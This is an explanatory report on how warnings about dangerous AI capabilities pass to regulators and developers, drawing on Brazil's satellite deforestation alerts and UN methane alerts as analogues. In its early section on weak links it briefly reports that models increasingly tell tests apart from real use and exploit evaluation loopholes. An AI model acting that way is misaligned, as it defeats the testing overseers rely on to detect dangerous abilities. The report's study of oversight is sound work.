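# Do early warnings about AI capability change what regulators, developers and courts do?

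## How a warning becomes a response

An early-warning system collects signs of a coming danger and passes them to people who can still act. Weather services run such systems for storms, health agencies for epidemics, and environmental agencies for illegal logging and air pollution. In the past few years, governments and companies have begun to build them for general-purpose AI models, which learn from very large collections of text, images and other data and can then do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering biology questions. Frontier models are the most capable of these at any given time. Their abilities grow quickly, and sometimes in ways their developers did not foresee, so developers and government institutes test new models for skills that could do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon.

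A worrying test result protects people only if someone acts on it. Regulators, developers and courts can act with a rule, an order, a fine, a new safeguard, a pause in development or a ruling. Any of these counts as an institutional response, but a statement of concern does not.

### What counts as an alert

A capability alert is a message to someone able to act that an AI system can do, or will soon be able to do, something consequential that earlier systems could not. For example, a tester might write to an energy ministry that a new model has broken into a simulated power-grid network without human help. If the model had broken into a real network, the letter would be an incident alert, a message that an AI system has already done something harmful or unauthorised. An incident alert usually rests on firmer evidence, because there is damage to point to, but a capability alert leaves more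 time to respond.

Forecasts are looser. A forecaster gives a date or a probability, often for AI in general, to anyone who cares to read it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, think officials underuse forecasts partly because an official who reads that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a particular decision would change the odds. A forecast becomes an alert when it concerns something near and specific and goes to a person who can act on it.

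A public appeal, such as an open letter, asks for action and may contain no new fact about any system. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) quotes a Politico interview in which US Representative Ted Lieu explained the problem with such appeals. He said other people's fear of frontier models did not give him enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". In practice the categories overlap, and the head of an AI company can put a test result, a prediction and an appeal in the same essay.

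### From detection to effect

Six things must happen before people are protected from a dangerous new AI ability. Someone must detect the ability, and someone, preferably a different person, must verify it. The finding must then reach a named person or office whose job is to read it. That recipient must have the authority to act and must use it, and the action must reduce the danger.

Take an invented case. A model called Heron can find and exploit flaws in the control software of waterworks, and an independent tester writes an entirely accurate alert about it. Her alert can still come to nothing at every link:

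- She detects the skill four months after the developer released Heron, and criminals found it first.
- She finds it in time, but the developer gives no second team access to the model. Nobody can repeat her result, and it stays a rumour.
- Others confirm it, and she sends it to a ministry's general inbox, where it sits.
- It reaches the right desk at a standards institute, which can publish guidance but cannot give orders to a software firm or a waterworks.
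- It reaches the water regulator, who could order plants to take their controls off the internet, and who puts the matter off because disconnection is expensive and nothing has happened yet.
- The regulator gives the order, every plant obeys, and attackers come in through a supplier that the order does not cover.

An accurate alert has an effect only if all six links in the chain hold. The probability of that is the product of each link's probability of holding, given that the earlier ones held. If every link had a probability of 0.8, for illustration, the product would be 0.8^6, or about 0.26, so roughly three in four accurate alerts would have no effect. Perfect detection would raise the figure only to 0.33. If nobody has authority to act, the product is zero however good the tests are.

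The early steps from warning to response are already weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that verifying a finding can itself be a crime, for instance if the only way to confirm that a model can design a controlled substance is to make the substance.

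### Finders, coordinators and defenders

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes a way to join these links together. The memo, published in June 2024 by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, divides the work among three roles. Finders are the company staff, government testers, contracted outside evaluators and independent researchers who identify a dangerous capability. A coordinator sorts their reports by urgency and sends each to the people who can use it. Defenders act on the threat. They include government agencies responsible for particular risks and AI companies, which can restrict access to a model. The longer study behind the memo adds others, such as firms that synthesise DNA to order.

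This process is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the cybersecurity practice in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer privately, so that it can be fixed before it is publicized. Privacy matters for AI too because, according to the longer study, success requires that hostile actors either don't yet know the capability exists or can't get hold of a system that has it. Alerting everyone at once tells hostile actors that the capability exists, so success then depends on keeping them from getting such a system.

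Kraprayoon and colleagues wanted Congress to put the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. They estimated its cost at $8 million a year, most of which would go to delivering warnings. Its 15 staff would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them at first from the five to ten companies with the most advanced models. Agencies with the relevant expertise would lead working groups of defenders, and the most serious cases would go to the president and the National Security Council.

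The longer study, based on interviews with 66 experts, identified four gaps in the American arrangements of the time. These gaps correspond fairly well to links in the chain.

| Gap | What the US lacked in mid-2024 | Link at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reliable tests, and agreement on which capabilities are dangerous | Detection, verification |
| Reporting | A clear place to send voluntary reports, and protection for those who send them | Delivery |
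| Coordination | An office with the mandate and staff to sort reports and pass them on | Delivery |
| Defence | Clear owners for some risks, above all models that act autonomously or deceive | Authority, action |

In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden executive order under which the Bureau was receiving mandatory reports. Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the order might not survive the next administration. One candidate for the coordinator's role today is the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", whose creation CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to make recommendations, and its tasks include a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks. The force is temporary and that review covers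 the reporting of incidents, so it still falls short of an office that receives capability alerts and routes them.

Four organisations recur in the AI cases. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is an independent research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own and has tested models in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI and researches its risks for the British government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute, evaluates models for the American government. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and receives formal warnings, called "qualified alerts", from the EU's scientific panel.

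### Did the alert cause the action?

Suppose a tester alerts a developer on Monday and the developer adds a safeguard on Friday. The response lag, the time from the alert to the first binding or costly action, is four days. The lag doesn't show whether the alert influenced the developer, because that depends on what the developer would have done without it.

A safeguard released days after a warning may have had another cause, such as a large customer threatening to leave. Engineers may also have been building it for months, with the release date already set, in which case the short gap suggests that the warning did little. A complicated safeguard that appears within days of a warning probably existed before it. The tester may even have known that the safeguard was coming and timed the warning to match. Developers' own publications make the order hard to establish, because a system card,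 the report that a developer publishes with a model, typically presents the alarming test results and the chosen safeguards together.

An alert that works prevents the harm it warned of, so it looks like a false alarm afterwards. A warning can also have effects its sender never intended. Sarma and colleagues discuss this as reflexivity, where forecasts of rapid AI progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress. Their precedent is Moore's Law, an observation about how quickly computer chips improve, which the industry adopted as a timetable. A prominent enough alert about a new AI capability could similarly prompt competitors to build it.

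The best evidence comes from random assignment. If a lottery decides which districts get alerts, any later difference between districts with and without them, beyond what chance would produce, is caused by the alerts. Few governments will run that experiment with a serious danger, so researchers look for accidents that resemble it, such as a sensor failing or a cloud hiding one district from a satellite while its neighbour stays in view. If enforcement drops where monitoring was interrupted, and nothing else about those places changed, the alerts were affecting enforcement. Brazil's satellite alerts for deforestation are the best-measured case for this reason.

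The next kind of evidence is a dated document, such as an order, a minute or a court filing, that names the alert as its reason. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because officials can cite the alert to justify something they already wanted to do. A draft of the same order written before the alert would show that the alert didn't prompt it, but outsiders rarely see drafts. Still, most of the evidence available for AI is of this kind, because the handful of developers and regulators all hear the same news in the same week, which leaves no unaffected group to compare them with.

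### Gradual and sudden signals

A gradual signal is a series of measurements in which each goes a little beyond the last and no single one forces a decision. The standard AI example is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A sudden signal is a single result or event far outside what people expected from the earlier record.

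The small coordinating office that Kraprayoon and colleagues propose would work as a "fire alarm", better suited to large jumps in capability than to small gains. If evidence of serious danger accumulated, Congress could pay for continuous monitoring that also tracks small gains, including those developers get by improving a model after its initial training. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to care about small gains. According to the paper, AI progress does not usually come in large discontinuous jumps as long as inputs such as computing power rise continuously, though the overall pace may accelerate.

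Whether a signal seems sudden depends partly on how often it is measured. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so a ministry that commissions an annual review sees a leap where a laboratory measuring monthly sees a smooth curve. Sarma and colleagues expect annual assessments to be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

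### Acting early or acting late

Everyone who receives an alert faces what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma": AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The first edition of their review, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), put more weight on the chance of sudden leaps in capability, which could leave no time to mitigate a risk. It also mentioned that early-warning systems may ease the dilemma.

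Two papers offer respectable arguments for acting early. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that the first studies of global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that these predictions prompted people to look for it. If governments had required proof of damage before taking the subject seriously, that proof would have come later. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when a risk spreads exponentially, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the burden of early action, such as extra safeguards after interim test results, often only adds up.

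A toy calculation shows how much that matters. Let p be the probability that the alert is right and L the damage in the first month if it is. Suppose the damage doubles each month until someone acts. The expected loss from waiting n months is then pL(2^n − 1), while safeguards cost c per month, or cn in total. If p is 0.1 and the wait is one month, early action is worthwhile only if c is below 0.1L. If the wait is six months, that limit rises to about 1.05L, so the same one-in-ten alert justifies safeguards about ten times as expensive.

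The calculation assumes, generously, that early action works completely and that its cost stops when the safeguard is no longer necessary. The worry about entrenchment is that the cost continues. Sarma and colleagues list other drawbacks that are hard to measure, including compliance burdens that favour large incumbents over start-ups, obstacles to defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody ever begins. They also observe that an appeal to catastrophe, pushed far enough, can justify almost any precaution. Both sides have a point. Which has the stronger case in a given instance depends on whether the harm compounds and whether the rule can be undone, and a warning about a capability does not establish either.

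An institution can change the choice it will face before a warning arrives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats the dilemma as a reason to produce evidence faster, through public transparency, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. DeepMind's paper instead distinguishes risks so severe that waiting for conclusive evidence is not an option from some others that can wait until the relevant capability is better understood, a few of which may turn out to be unfounded. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to fix concrete triggers in advance, such as an AI system completing a multi-week software project on its own, and to tie security measures to what a model has demonstrably done in testing, before its release. Agreeing on a trigger beforehand lets decision-makers debate how much evidence is enough while there is still time.

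## Brazil's satellite deforestation alerts

Brazil decided in advance who would receive an alert about illegal forest clearing and what the recipient could do in response. Since 2004, its National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has used a system called DETER to search satellite images for new clearings in the Amazon. INPE sends the locations to IBAMA, the federal environmental police, whose officers can fine the people responsible and destroy their tractors. Clouds interrupt the alerts in different places in different years, and where this happens has little to do with who is clearing the forest. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses those interruptions to estimate how much enforcement reduces clearing.

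### From satellite image to fine

In the early 2000s, IBAMA's officers relied on their own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline. Helicopter searches had a short range and put the officers in considerable danger. INPE had mapped the whole region by satellite every year since 1988 through its PRODES programme, but an annual map usually shows how much forest has gone only after the people who cut it have finished. *Estimating the Value of Near-real-time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation* (Mullan, West and colleagues) gives this delay as one reason why clearing stayed high in the decade after the mapping began.

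DETER is faster than PRODES but less detailed. Its original version used a sensor that photographs the entire Amazon every day at a resolution of 250 metres, compared with 20 to 30 metres for PRODES. INPE compares images from two dates, marks any patch that has lost its vegetation and issues an alert with the coordinates. IBAMA uses the alerts to decide where to send officers, who look for evidence of illegal clearing on the ground before they punish anyone. At first INPE combined the alerts into a map every two weeks. In 2011 it began processing images daily and sending IBAMA the results every weekday. According to Mullan and colleagues, INPE issued more than 70,000 alerts from 2004 to 2017, covering about 88,000 square kilometres.

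Most of the clearing was illegal. A landholder needs official permission to remove native vegetation and may clear at most 20 percent of a property in the Amazon. Nobody may clear public land that the state has not yet assigned to a use. Officials told Assunção and colleagues informally that more than 90 percent of clearing over two decades broke the law. People usually clear land to make pasture or to claim public land, so offenders tend to stay, and officers who come months later still have some chance of finding them.

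By then it is usually too late to impose the heaviest penalties. Brazilian law lets officers combine several penalties for one offence. They nearly always issue a fine, but IBAMA collects few of its fines in the Amazon. They can also embargo the land, which blocks the owner's access to rural credit, and seize or destroy equipment. Losing a tractor is expensive, but offenders move it when the job is done, so officers can take it only if they arrive during the clearing. Offenders may also face civil and criminal charges, and the section on courts discusses satellite images as evidence.

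### The trouble with a simple comparison

Clearing fell by more than 70 percent between 2004 and 2012, but comparing clearing before and after 2004 does not isolate the effect of the alerts, because other things changed in the same years. DETER was one part of a federal action plan, known by its Portuguese initials PPCDAm, that also reorganised how government agencies worked together. The government created new protected areas, restricted credit for illegal clearers and, from 2008, published a list of the worst municipalities, which then faced closer surveillance. Soy traders and meatpackers promised to stop buying from newly cleared land. Farming also became less profitable for a while, and Mullan and colleagues cite an estimate that weaker economic conditions explain nearly half of the clearing avoided from 2005 to 2009.

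Comparing municipalities with many fines to municipalities with few doesn't show the effect of enforcement either, because IBAMA sends its officers where forest is disappearing. A municipality that loses a lot of forest gets many fines, even if every visit by IBAMA prevents some further loss. When Assunção and colleagues regressed clearing on the previous year's fines, the coefficient was 0.0002, indistinguishable from zero. It is more plausible that officers reduce clearing, clearing attracts officers, and the two effects roughly cancel in the data than that enforcement does nothing.

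Cloud cover helps with this problem. IBAMA gets fewer alerts from a municipality that is cloudy for much of the year, so it sends fewer officers there and issues fewer fines. If more forest is cleared there the following year, the reduced enforcement is a plausible cause, because people in the municipality don't control the cloud cover.

Economists call such a variable an instrument. A valid instrument must shift the supposed cause, here enforcement, and must affect the outcome only through that cause. Data can confirm the first condition, but researchers have to argue for the second, with support from indirect tests.

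### The two regressions

The sample covers 521 municipalities, nearly all of those in the Amazon biome, from 2006 to 2016, with each year running from August to July. No dataset records where IBAMA deployed its officers, so Assunção and colleagues use fines for deforestation as a sign that officers were present. Their figures for cleared area come from PRODES, which uses a different satellite and selects images from the dry season, so clouds that block an alert mostly don't prevent the clearing from being measured.

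The first stage estimates how clouds change enforcement:

F(i,t) = β·C(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + α(i) + φ(t) + ε(i,t)

F is the number of fines in municipality i in year t. C is the average share of the municipality that clouds hid from DETER, from 0 to 1. X is the set of controls for rainfall, temperature, farm prices and any area that PRODES could not observe. The term α(i) accounts for permanent differences between municipalities, such as soil, and φ(t) accounts for anything that affected the whole Amazon in a given year, such as a change in federal policy. The error term ε is the remaining variation.

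The second stage estimates how enforcement changes clearing a year later:

D(i,t) = δ·F̂(i,t−1) + θ·X(i,t) + ψ(i) + λ(t) + ξ(i,t)

D is the cleared area on a scale that behaves like a logarithm but allows zeros, so that changes in small and large municipalities are compared in percentage terms. F̂ is the number of fines predicted by the first stage. Using the prediction instead of the actual number removes the fines that IBAMA issued because there was a lot of clearing. The remaining terms serve the same purpose as before. The one-year lag allows time for potential offenders to notice that officers have been present.

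The main estimates are β = −9.66 and δ = −0.0503. To see what they mean, take a municipality where cloud cover rises by ten percentage points, so that C goes up by 0.1:

- The number of fines falls by 0.1 × 9.66, or about 0.97.
- D rises the next year by 0.97 × 0.0503, or about 0.049, which on this scale is roughly 5 percent more clearing.
- The average municipality lost 13.3 square kilometres a year, so the extra loss is about 0.66 square kilometres.

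As a check, the researchers also regressed clearing directly on the previous year's cloud cover, leaving out fines. The coefficient is 0.4863, so a rise of 0.1 in cloud cover again gives a rise of 0.049 in clearing. The two results must match because δ is the ratio of cloud's effect on clearing to its effect on fines, and 0.4863 divided by 9.66 is 0.0503.

One additional fine is therefore associated with about 5 percent less clearing the next year, or some 65 hectares in the average municipality. The fine itself probably causes little of that reduction. It is a proxy for a visit by officers, who may also have burned a bulldozer, so issuing more fines without more visits would not save IBAMA 65 hectares per fine. Scaled up, the estimate implies that 50 percent more enforcement reduces clearing by about 25 percent, but the uncertainty is large. A conventional 95 percent interval for δ runs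 from about −0.096 to −0.004, so the same increase in enforcement could reduce clearing by as little as 2 percent or as much as 40 percent.

The first stage is the more direct evidence on whether a warning changes what an institution does. Without alerts, IBAMA issued fewer fines in the same municipality, under the same laws and federal government. The size of the effect depends somewhat on the years included. In a separate regression that covers all eleven years, β is −5.5, and a ten-point increase in cloud cover reduces fines by 5.6 percent. In monthly data, fines fall significantly about two months after a cloudy month, which gives a rough estimate of the response lag, including the time IBAMA needs to process the penalty.

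### How much forest did the system save?

Assunção and colleagues used their coefficients to simulate total forest loss in the Amazon from 2007 to 2016 under two scenarios. With no monitoring or enforcement, the simulated loss was 338,000 square kilometres, compared with an observed loss of 69,500. Without DETER, but with IBAMA still issuing fines at its average rate from 2002 to 2004, the simulated loss was 279,000. The difference between this second figure and the observed loss implies that the satellite system saved about 210,000 square kilometres of forest, close to the area of Belarus.

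These totals are much less trustworthy than the finding that enforcement reduces clearing. The simulated Amazon loses 338,000 square kilometres in ten years, or about 34,000 a year. That is about twice the historical average, since Mullan and colleagues report that PRODES recorded a little over 500,000 from 1988 through 2020, or about 15,000 a year. Such losses are possible, but the data contain nothing similar. A typical change in cloud cover alters a municipality's count by about two fines, yet the simulation assumes the same linear relationship in places where IBAMA issued dozens. The second simulated history also attributes every change in fines after 2004 to DETER, although the action plan changed enforcement in other ways.

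Using a different method, Mullan and colleagues estimate that even more forest was saved, 467,000 to 471,000 square kilometres between 2001 and 2015. Their figure includes an indirect effect, in which high commodity prices led to less clearing once satellite monitoring began. It is more than twice the area actually cleared in those years, and the same caution applies.

The cloud study circulates in several editions with different headline numbers, which people quote interchangeably. The published 2023 article estimates that 50 percent more enforcement reduces clearing by 25 percent. The working paper, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019), estimates that halving enforcement increases clearing by 44 percent. That estimate depends on a plain logarithmic scale. The 2023 article reports the same coefficient on that scale with a more cautious margin of error,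 and it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent significance level. The working paper also estimates an average of 27,000 square kilometres saved per year, which agrees with the first simulation in the 2023 article. The authors' university lists that article as *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), with an abstract that puts the saving at "over 22,000" a year, which does not match the published simulation.

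### Could clouds affect clearing some other way?

The estimate depends on the assumption that, given the controls, clouds affect clearing only by keeping IBAMA away. Rain is the most obvious reason this could be false, since cloudy places are wetter, and rain makes forest harder to burn and roads harder to drive on. The regressions control for rainfall and temperature, and the result barely changes with weather data from another source. But weather stations are scarce in the Amazon, so these controls are imprecise and may miss some of the weather's effect.

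Assunção and colleagues used placebo tests to check for such leaks. If clouds affect clearing by reducing enforcement, next year's clouds should have no connection with this year's clearing, and they found none. Clouds should also have had no effect before DETER existed. Using separate cloud data from NASA, they found mostly no effect from 2002 to 2004 (the 2002 effect was in the opposite direction) and a consistent effect from 2006 onwards. This is the best evidence for the assumption, because a direct effect of weather on clearing would have been present before 2004 too, unless something else about the weather's role changed in the same year.

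Another problem is that state environmental agencies also receive the alerts, as Mullan and colleagues report. If a cloudy year reduces state inspections as well as IBAMA's, the regression attributes the effect of both to IBAMA's fines. That would exaggerate the effect of each federal fine, but the conclusion that the alerts reduce clearing, through everyone who acts on them, would still hold.

The instrument is also barely strong enough. Economists commonly want a first-stage F-statistic of at least ten, which measures how well the instrument predicts the cause. Here it is 10.11, and it falls to around nine in several robustness checks. A weak instrument can distort the estimate and make the margin of error look narrower than it is.

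Assunção and colleagues argued in 2019 that clouds move around too much to give landowners useful cover, since someone who clears forest for pasture has to remain on the land after the sky has cleared. Landowners could in principle wait for clouds, because INPE publishes the cloud data, but the later regressions show no detectable increase in clearing during the cloudy year itself, which is consistent with the 2019 argument.

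People who clear forest might instead move to a neighbouring municipality. The 2019 edition tests this by measuring clearing in the surrounding municipalities when enforcement increases in one of them. It defines neighbours as municipalities that share a border, the three nearest, or those whose centre lies within 100 kilometres. Under all three definitions, clearing fell among the neighbours too, perhaps because people there heard about the inspections. The test would miss clearing that moved further away, for instance to the Cerrado, the savanna that borders the Amazon. The 2019 abstract states that displacement does not drive the results, but the 2023 abstract omits that sentence.

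### The effect on homicides

The alerts might also affect the number of killings if they bring police into places that otherwise see few of them. Land in the Amazon often has no clear owner, and people sometimes use guns to settle disputes over it. *DETERring more than Deforestation* (Araujo, Possebom and Setti, 2025) studies killings using the same cloud cover, municipalities and years.

The direction of the effect is not obvious beforehand. In their model, a person chooses between ordinary work, illegal clearing and other crime. Stricter enforcement makes clearing less attractive, and some of those who give it up find a job while others turn to drug trafficking or theft. Violence falls if

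r_crime / (r_work + r_crime) < P_clearing / P_crime

where r is the return to an activity and P the probability that it leads to violence. If other crime accounts for a quarter of the combined return to the two alternatives, enforcement reduces violence as long as clearing is more than a quarter as likely as other crime to turn violent.

Araujo and colleagues estimate that one more fine reduces the homicide rate by 0.73 per 100,000 inhabitants, where the average rate is 28.16. Scaled to the average level of enforcement and the region's population, this comes to 1,477 killings prevented per year. They describe that as a 15 percent reduction, although 1,477 is nearer 17 percent of the 8,790 deaths a year they use as the base. Because officials in remote areas often misclassify killings, the homicide count also includes deaths of undetermined intent and deaths recorded as suicide. They report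 similar results with other definitions.

The study broadens the case for the alerts but does not independently support the original result, because an error in the cloud method would affect both. Like the forest totals, it also extrapolates from the effect of one fine to the effect of all of them.

### Alerts without enforcement

Cloud cover over a municipality stops both the alerts and the enforcement that follows them, so the study cannot show what an alert would achieve if nobody followed it up. It also cannot show why enforcement works. Landowners may be afraid of getting caught, or they may have lost the machinery they would have used next, and Assunção and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish the two. Because the study uses fines to stand in for every kind of penalty, it cannot compare the effectiveness of fines, embargoes and seizures. Clouds also often delay an alert without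 cancelling it, since the cleared land is still visible once they pass, so part of the measured effect must come from late warnings.

Separating the effect of information from that of enforcement would require a period when the alerts continued but enforcers stopped responding, and Brazil had something close to one. Araujo and colleagues write that the government gradually dismantled the enforcement system after 2016, particularly under President Jair Bolsonaro (2019 to 2022). IBAMA's sanctions in the region had weakened by 2020. *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* (2026), an article in the Brazilian science magazine Superinteressante, says that Bolsonaro's government loosened inspection and punishment and ended the action plan, and that clearing in the Amazon rose by 60 percent. Meanwhile, INPE kept publishing DETER figures, in a series that runs from 2016 to the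 present. President Lula's government resumed the action plan in 2023.

| Period | Satellite information | Enforcement | Clearing in the Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2003 | Annual maps | Tips, intelligence, helicopters | High |
| 2004–2012 | DETER alerts | Action plan, officers sent to alert sites | Down by more than 70 percent |
| 2019–2022 | DETER alerts | Loosened, action plan ended | Up by 60 percent |
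| 2023–2026 | DETER alerts | Action plan resumed | Down by 71 percent from the 2022 level |

Deforestation is now lower than it was at the end of the first decline. PRODES, the official measure, recorded 3,335 square kilometres of clearing between August 2025 and July 2026, the least since the series began in 1988. The previous low was 4,571, in 2012. The latest figure is a fall of 71 percent in four years, which implies that about 11,600 square kilometres were cleared in the year to July 2022. The area under alert also fell, from 4,495 square kilometres in the previous twelve months to 2,874 in the latest twelve, according to *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano* (Brandão 2026), a report for the state news agency.

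Continued alerts did not prevent a large rise in clearing when the government lost interest in acting on them. This is fairly strong evidence that satellite information does not protect forest by itself, for example by embarrassing landowners or politicians. It is weaker evidence about how much enforcement contributed. Before the worst of the decline in enforcement, Climate Policy Initiative's *O Brasil sabe como deter o desmatamento na Amazônia* (2019), a policy brief based on the cloud study, estimated that a 50 percent budget cut then under discussion could raise clearing by 45 percent. The actual rise of 60 percent is not far off, but nobody can call the forecast successful without knowing how far enforcement fell.

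A government that neglects inspections may also lead landowners to expect that it will eventually pardon illegal clearing, as Congress did in 2012 when it revised the Forest Code and pardoned clearing from before 2008. According to Mullan and colleagues, that change cut the area owners had to restore by 58 percent. Landowners who expect another pardon have less reason to fear a visit from IBAMA. Clearing was also rising before Bolsonaro took office. In the 2019 edition of the cloud study, the average municipality lost 8.2 square kilometres of forest in 2012 and 13.7 in 2016, while INPE was already processing images every day.

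The same problem affects the recovery, because the resumed action plan includes more than inspections. TNOnline's *Desmatamento na Amazônia registra maior recuo da década* (2026) mentions incentives for municipalities that control clearing. Results also varied between states under the same federal alert system. In the latest year, the area under alert fell by 49 percent in Mato Grosso and rose by 32.5 percent in Roraima.

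Agency budgets give a rough sense of the balance between information and enforcement. The 2019 edition uses annual budgets of $560 million for IBAMA and $125 million for INPE. Both agencies do much besides protecting the Amazon, so neither figure is the true cost of that work, but most of the combined budget goes to IBAMA, which has to send people into the forest.

Brazil's legislature can also weaken the system by loosening land protections, even if funding for satellites and inspectors stays the same. TNOnline reports that the Senate recently approved a bill to move part of the Jamanxim National Forest, in the state of Pará, into a protected category with looser environmental rules, which allows ranching and lets occupants obtain legal title. If the bill becomes law, DETER will still detect clearings there, but IBAMA may find that more of them are legal.

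## Methane, forest-patrol and air-pollution alerts

In Brazil, the agency that receives deforestation alerts can fine people and burn their tractors. Other environmental alerts often go to someone with less power, or with less reason to use it. The United Nations sends methane alerts to governments and oil companies that are free to ignore them. Villagers in the Peruvian Amazon get forest alerts but cannot fine anyone. In China, city officials used to supply the air-pollution readings their superiors judged them by.

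### Methane leaks seen from space

Methane, the main component of natural gas, warms the planet about 80 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over 20 years. A broken pipeline or an unlit gas flare can release tonnes of it an hour. Repairs are often cheap, and the operator can sell the gas it saves. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) launched the Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) in 2023 to tell governments and operators about the largest leaks.

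UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025) explains how the system finds methane plumes. A satellite instrument with a wide view detects areas with unusually high methane. Satellites with sharper images then locate the source, and others that pass over frequently monitor it. Software trained on thousands of hand-labelled plumes searches the images, and analysts check its results. The satellites miss emissions below about 100 kilograms an hour. Most also pass over around noon, so they can miss short leaks at other times of day.

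When the methane comes from an oil or gas site, UNEP notifies a "focal point", an official nominated by the government to receive the alerts. By late 2025, 25 countries had nominated one. UNEP also notifies the company concerned if it belongs to the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0, UNEP's voluntary reporting scheme. The focal point is supposed to find out what happened, have the leak fixed if possible and reply to UNEP. UNEP can encourage this but can't require it. It publishes the alerts online and marks which ones received a reply.

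UNEP counts a response when the focal point sends detailed information about the leak, even if nobody has repaired it. It has updated its totals since the 2025 report, in a press release, UNEP (2026), and then in a November statement that appears in Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026).

| Date | Alerts sent so far | Share answered | Repairs documented so far |
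|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | – | 1% | 6 |
| Late 2025 | Over 3,500 | 12% | 25, in 10 countries |
| June 2026 | Over 5,000 | 13% | Over 40, in 10 countries |
| November 2026 | – | – | 46, in 13 countries |

The increase from 1 to 12 percent is hard to interpret because UNEP changed its unit in between. It used to send a notification for each plume, but in 2025 it began to group plumes by source. According to New Energy World, the rate is now the number of sources that received a response divided by the number under alert over the previous 12 months. Suppose a satellite detects one plume from each of nine sources and 91 plumes from a tenth. If an operator responds only about one of the nine, the response rate is 1 percent of plumes but 10 percent of sources.

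If the 2024 figure was a share of plumes, part of the twelvefold increase could come from the change of unit. Some of the increase is probably real, since UNEP documented 19 repairs in the year after its 2024 report and only six before it. But after the unit changed, the rate rose by only about one percentage point from late 2025 to June 2026.

The unanswered alerts are concentrated in certain countries. In June 2026, ten countries had response rates of at least 80 percent, while the global rate was 13 percent, so those ten can account for at most 13/80, or about a sixth, of the sources under alert. UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies, which is helping to pay for the work, want countries to reach 80 percent by 2030. By November, thirteen countries had. UNEP named four newcomers, so one of the original ten had presumably fallen below 80 percent, which is possible because the rate covers a rolling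 12 months. More countries could reach 80 percent without raising the global rate much if those with the most leaks still don't respond.

Alerts lead to repairs less often than to replies. According to the 2025 report, more than 900 sources, or 88 percent of the total, had received no response. That implies slightly over 1,000 sources under alert, about 120 or more of them with a reply. The 19 repairs documented over roughly the same period amount to about 2 percent of the sources.

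### Would the operators have fixed the leaks anyway?

UNEP credits MARS with repairs that it "facilitated or verified", which includes some repairs the alerts did not cause. The response lag is also hard to measure. On 22 June 2025, satellites detected leaks from two pipelines in Turkmenistan's Abadanchylyk gas field, and the state company Turkmengaz repaired both on 24 June. UNEP had already sent a notification about one of the leaks in October 2024, so the lag for that leak was either two days or eight months, depending on whether it is counted from the June detection or the October notification.

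The best evidence that an alert made a difference comes from Algeria, where UNEP says a MARS alert led to the repair of a leak that had lasted for decades. After that long, the timing of the repair is unlikely to be a coincidence. At Zaggut in Libya, by contrast, strong winds blew out a flare, and the operator relit it after getting safety clearance. The event lasted about four hours. UNEP lists the relighting among the actions taken in response to its notifications, but the operator would almost certainly have relit the flare without a satellite alert, which may not have arrived before the flare was relit.

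Recipients with direct control over the site seem to respond best. Argentina's provinces own their natural resources under the constitution, and UNEP sends alerts to provincial officials, who have answered all of them. In Yemen, the focal point works inside SEPOC, a national oil company. SEPOC also answers every alert, although it has no methane detectors of its own, and it has temporarily shut down fields when repairs failed.

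These are selected successes, however. Governments that want to deal with their leaks are more likely to nominate a focal point, so comparing countries with and without one would overstate the nomination's effect.

Regulation could give the other recipients a reason to act. The International Energy Agency notice *Tackling methane emissions would strengthen energy security amid crisis* reports that Canada and the European Union recently introduced strong rules on emissions from oil and gas production. Canada was also among the four countries that passed the 80 percent mark between June and November 2026. The rules may have helped, but one country's timing is weak evidence. The MARS figures do show that most alerts go unanswered even when the information is free, the remedy is cheap and there is some publicity.

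### Paid patrols in the Peruvian Amazon

Forest alerts rarely reach the people who live closest to the deforestation in time for them to act. Slough, Kopas and Urpelainen (2021), in *Satellite-based deforestation alerts with training and incentives for patrolling facilitate community monitoring*, tested a programme that passed alerts from Global Forest Watch, a free website run by the World Resources Institute, to indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon. The programme also trained residents to use the alerts and paid them to patrol.

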